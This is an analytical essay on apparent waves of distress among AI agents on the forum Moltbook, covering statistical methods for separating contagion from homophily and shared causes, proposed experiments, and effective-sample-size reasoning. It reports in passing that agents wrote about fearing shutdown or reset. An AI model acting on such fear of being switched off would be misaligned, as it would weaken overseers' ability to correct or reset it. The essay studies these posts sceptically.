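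In human outbreaks, symptoms often follow a pattern that people already know. EBSCO describes them as often identical to the known effects of an infection or chemical, and the German patients with tic-like behaviours shouted a YouTuber's phrases, such as "flying sharks". Among people, shared phrases are strong evidence of influence, because two strangers are unlikely to come up with the same odd phrase separately. They are much weaker evidence among agents, because models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that fear being switched off, and two copies of one model may well write the same sentence about that fear. Ning Li cites another analysis in which about a third of Moltbook's messages duplicated viral templates. Agents may have copied these from one another, but one owner could also have posted the same text from many accounts.

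Human symptoms can last for hours or months, but an agent's distress normally ends with the session. It can persist if the agent's software saves a note such as "I am afraid of being reset", which the agent will then read at the start of every later session. Li and colleagues found no lasting influence from the posts that Moltbook agents discussed, and found that the most active agents changed their topics least. They attributed the agents' development mainly to the underlying model or the initial prompt.

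Persistence also includes whether an effect carries over to behaviour outside the forum. Astral Codex Ten discusses a hypothetical agent religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, and whether its members would stop using tools that day in their ordinary work. Similarly, an agent that despairs in a thread but then finishes its owner's tasks as usual shows a much narrower effect than a pupil who is too ill to attend school.

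Observers can prolong an outbreak among humans, because the arrival of ambulances and reporters seems to confirm the danger. On Moltbook, people could also create the apparent symptoms, since owners could tell their agents to post whatever would draw attention and a security flaw let people post as any agent. According to Ning Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

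The biggest obstacle to the comparison is that an agent has no body to examine. In a school, doctors can take temperatures, test blood and see that a pupil is hyperventilating, even if no gas caused it. An agent's distressed text is both the symptom and the report of it. Researchers can also measure the agent's activations, but that doesn't test whether it feels anything. Diagnosing mass psychogenic illness also requires ruling out a physical cause, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program.

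### Three explanations for similar messages

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy named Ian might follow his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. Or the two might be friends because they both like thrills. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Similar messages from agents have the same kinds of explanation:

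- **Influence.** An agent writes a distressed reply because it has read a distressed post.
- **Like-with-like grouping**, or homophily. Agents with gloomy instructions choose gloomy threads, and they would have written gloomily anywhere.
- **Shared cause.** The agents have the same training, prompt or condition, such as memory loss or a broken tool, and it leads each of them to write distressed text.

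Grouping can be hard to spot. In an example from *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries also change their weight. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weights might conclude that one had influenced the other.

How to stop a wave depends on its cause. Holding Joey back protects Ian only if Joey influences him. Similarly, deleting the first distressed post would help if agents were influencing one another, but if a broken tool was upsetting them all, someone would have to fix the tool. The causes can also combine. One pupil's collapse is more alarming in a school where everyone has heard a rumour about gas.

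### Why forum records can't separate them

Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data can't generally separate influence from grouping on a hidden trait. Applied to a forum, the argument goes as follows:

1. An agent's private instructions affect how gloomily it writes.
2. They also affect which posts it answers.
3. If agent A answers agent B, their instructions are therefore more likely than usual to be similar.
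4. B's earlier gloom is evidence about B's instructions, and so about A's.
5. B's earlier gloom therefore predicts A's later gloom, even if A ignores the tone of what it reads.

Controlling for A's own earlier messages doesn't solve the problem, because they only partly reveal its instructions. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it either. Researchers need either strong assumptions about how behaviour works or measurements of the hidden traits, but on Moltbook only the owners can see the full instructions.

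One argument for influence relies on one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, while a shared cause should affect both equally. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study that suggested obesity spreads between friends. Researchers might be tempted to use it on Moltbook too, because agents there rarely return each other's comments.

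Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument by running 5,000 simulations of networks of 400 people who had a hidden trait but no influence on one another. The friends' earlier values still helped to predict a person's later value, and the difference between the two directions was positive in about 77% of runs, when it should have been positive in half. The method had therefore detected influence where there was none, although most of the false effects were negative, so people would have seemed to move away from their friends.

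Shalizi and Thomas also proposed a test that doesn't require knowing who is connected to whom. Researchers would split the network randomly in half, use one half's past to predict the other half's present, and repeat this with many splits. Under their assumptions, the prediction can work only if there is influence. But the test would often miss real influence, and an outage that upset everyone on a forum for several days could produce a false alarm.

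### Contagious acne and height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, showed how the problem can arise in real data. They applied standard methods for detecting social contagion to between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents who had each named a friend. They looked for contagion in acne, height and headaches, which they thought unlikely to spread between friends.

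The methods detected an apparent peer effect in acne, headaches and height. Having a friend with acne multiplied an adolescent's odds of acne by 1.62, and having a friend with headaches multiplied the odds of headaches by 1.47. An extra 10 cm in a friend's height was associated with nearly 2 cm in the adolescent's own height. When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the environment that friends share, all three effects shrank and lost statistical significance.

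Only the height result was clear to begin with. The 95% confidence intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) both include 1, the value for no effect, although the paper's abstract calls both results significant. Headaches are also an odd choice of something that shouldn't spread, because they are among the most common symptoms in psychogenic outbreaks. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* explains that a false height effect can appear when the analysis doesn't properly account for the link between a person's height at one age and at the next.

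Christakis defended the obesity research in an email quoted in Yale Daily News' *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009). He accepted that grouping and shared environments help produce clusters, but argued that his analysis had accounted for them. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* makes the fair objection that critics can't settle the question by reanalyzing real data, because nobody knows how much influence the data contain.

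Researchers could run a similar check on a forum by testing whether a post's tone correlates with the tone of comments the replying agent wrote before the post existed. The post can't have influenced those comments, so any correlation must come from grouping or a shared cause. Its size would show roughly how much of the ordinary correlation between posts and replies to discount. Existing archives contain the data needed for this check.

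### Tests that can separate them in agents

Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether a friend does it too, let alone repeat the experiment. They can do this with agents, and repeat it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other applies.

| Test | Influence | Like-with-like grouping | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each agent before it reads the thread | Calm before, distressed after | Already distressed, unlike agents that avoid the thread | Already distressed, like agents that avoid the thread |
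| Assign agents at random to a distressed or a neutral scripted post | More distress after the distressed post | No difference | No difference |
| Rerun with the peers' messages removed | Distress falls | Distress remains | Distress remains |
| Repeat with different models | The post affects any susceptible model | Distress follows the instructions | Distress follows the model if training is the cause, or appears in many models if a condition is |
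| Start a fresh session without saved notes | Distress ends | Distress remains while the instructions do | Distress remains while the cause does |

One test is to check whether agents are distressed before they read the thread. A question about distress could suggest it to the agent, so it is safer to question a copy and let the original read the thread. The question should be neutral, such as a request for the copy to describe its current situation. Agents that are calm before reading can still share a tendency to become distressed, so this test is weak without the others.

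**Random exposure.** *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) studied people but offers a useful template. Apparent human and bot accounts gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. Some awards praised the recipient's logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, while others were presented as random lottery prizes. The researchers then followed the recipients' behaviour and its spread to other users. The awards encouraged users to communicate directly, but the researchers concluded that people may be resilient to such simple attempts at manipulation.

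The lottery award is the part worth copying, because it separates the effect of praise from the effect of receiving any award. An equivalent test for agents would use two posts that state the same facts about memory loss, one in anguish and one matter-of-factly. Comparing the matter-of-fact post with a third post on an unrelated subject would show how much distress the topic causes by itself.

Such an experiment could be small. About 300 independent replies in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in distressed replies from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Replies from identical agents to an identical post may not be independent, so the experiment should vary the agents' instructions and the wording of the posts.

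*Not All Flips Are Conformity* removed the peers' messages as a control when testing for changes of answer, and studies of distress need this control just as much. Each agent needs several reruns because its tone will vary even with the same input. Removing a post also removes its facts, so the test measures the combined influence of facts and tone.

Durupinar also simulated a calm plaza, which removed the shared cause of alarm because nothing in the setting was frightening. In the plaza, unlike in the evacuation, an agent's alarm was still linked to its neighbours' earlier alarm after controlling for differences between runs and for a trend over time. An agent that perceived alarmed neighbours became slightly more negative and more aroused at its next appraisal. This is better evidence of influence, although alarm was rare in the plaza and only 9 of the 20 runs had agents with alarmed neighbours.

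Ben chaabane and colleagues warn that the links they found between posts and replies show association, not cause, and they call for controlled simulations that vary the model, prompt, memory and rules of interaction. Changing every agent's model at once can give misleading results, though, because the agents meant to start a panic may then express too little alarm for others to catch, as Durupinar's GPT-4o-mini agents did. Starting the panic with a scripted post avoids this, because every model then reads the same distress.

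Researchers should restart distressed agents both with and without their saved notes. If the distress returns only with the notes, the notes are bringing it back. Distress that also appears in new agents that never saw the thread points to the prompt, the training or some continuing condition.

### How many reports are there really?

Suppose that 1,000 agents report the same problem. If their errors are correlated, the reports are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. When every pair of reports has the same correlation ρ between its errors, the effective number of reports is

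n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This comes from the variance of an average. If each report has error variance σ², the average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m. The average of n correlated reports has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

For 1,000 reports with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9 ≈ 9.9.

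A thousand reports therefore carry the weight of about ten. The table shows how the effective number changes with the correlation.

| Reports | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

More reports soon stop helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. (Shao and colleagues' figures for three reports are slightly lower than this formula gives, because they measured the evidence in agreeing yes-or-no reports and not the precision of an average.)

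The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation for distress among agents. Influence between agents would raise it, but so would a shared model, prompt or owner. Ning Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. If each owner's agents always agreed with one another, 1.5 million reports would count as at most about 17,000 independent reports, and fewer if many owners used the same model.

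Only correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent reports. If 1,000 agents report that a server is down because each tried to use it and failed, they agree because their reports are accurate. But if they would all have reported a failure whether or not the server was working, their agreement adds very little evidence that it is down.

### Contagious reports can still be true

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault is damaging agents' saved notes. An agent complains 60% of the time if there is a fault and 20% of the time if there isn't. One complaint raises the probability of a fault to 25%, and three independent complaints raise it to 75%. If the second and third agents are only repeating the first, the probability stays at 25%, because the repeated complaints add no evidence but the first one still counts.

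An agent that reads a peer's complaint might check its own notes and find the same damage, which it would otherwise have missed. Its report would then add evidence, even though the peer's message prompted it.

Investigators should be careful here, because human outbreaks that look psychogenic can have a physical cause. The British pupils seemed to fit the pattern of mass psychogenic illness, but they had eaten contaminated cucumbers. In Tennessee, the first smell may have been real.

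If an agent reports that its notes are damaged, someone can open the files and look, but there is no equivalent check for a report of distress. Evidence of contagion would therefore reduce the number of independent reports without settling what the first report meant. Ruling out contagion wouldn't settle it either, because a thousand agents that had never read each other's posts could all describe the same anguish if they had learned from the same text.
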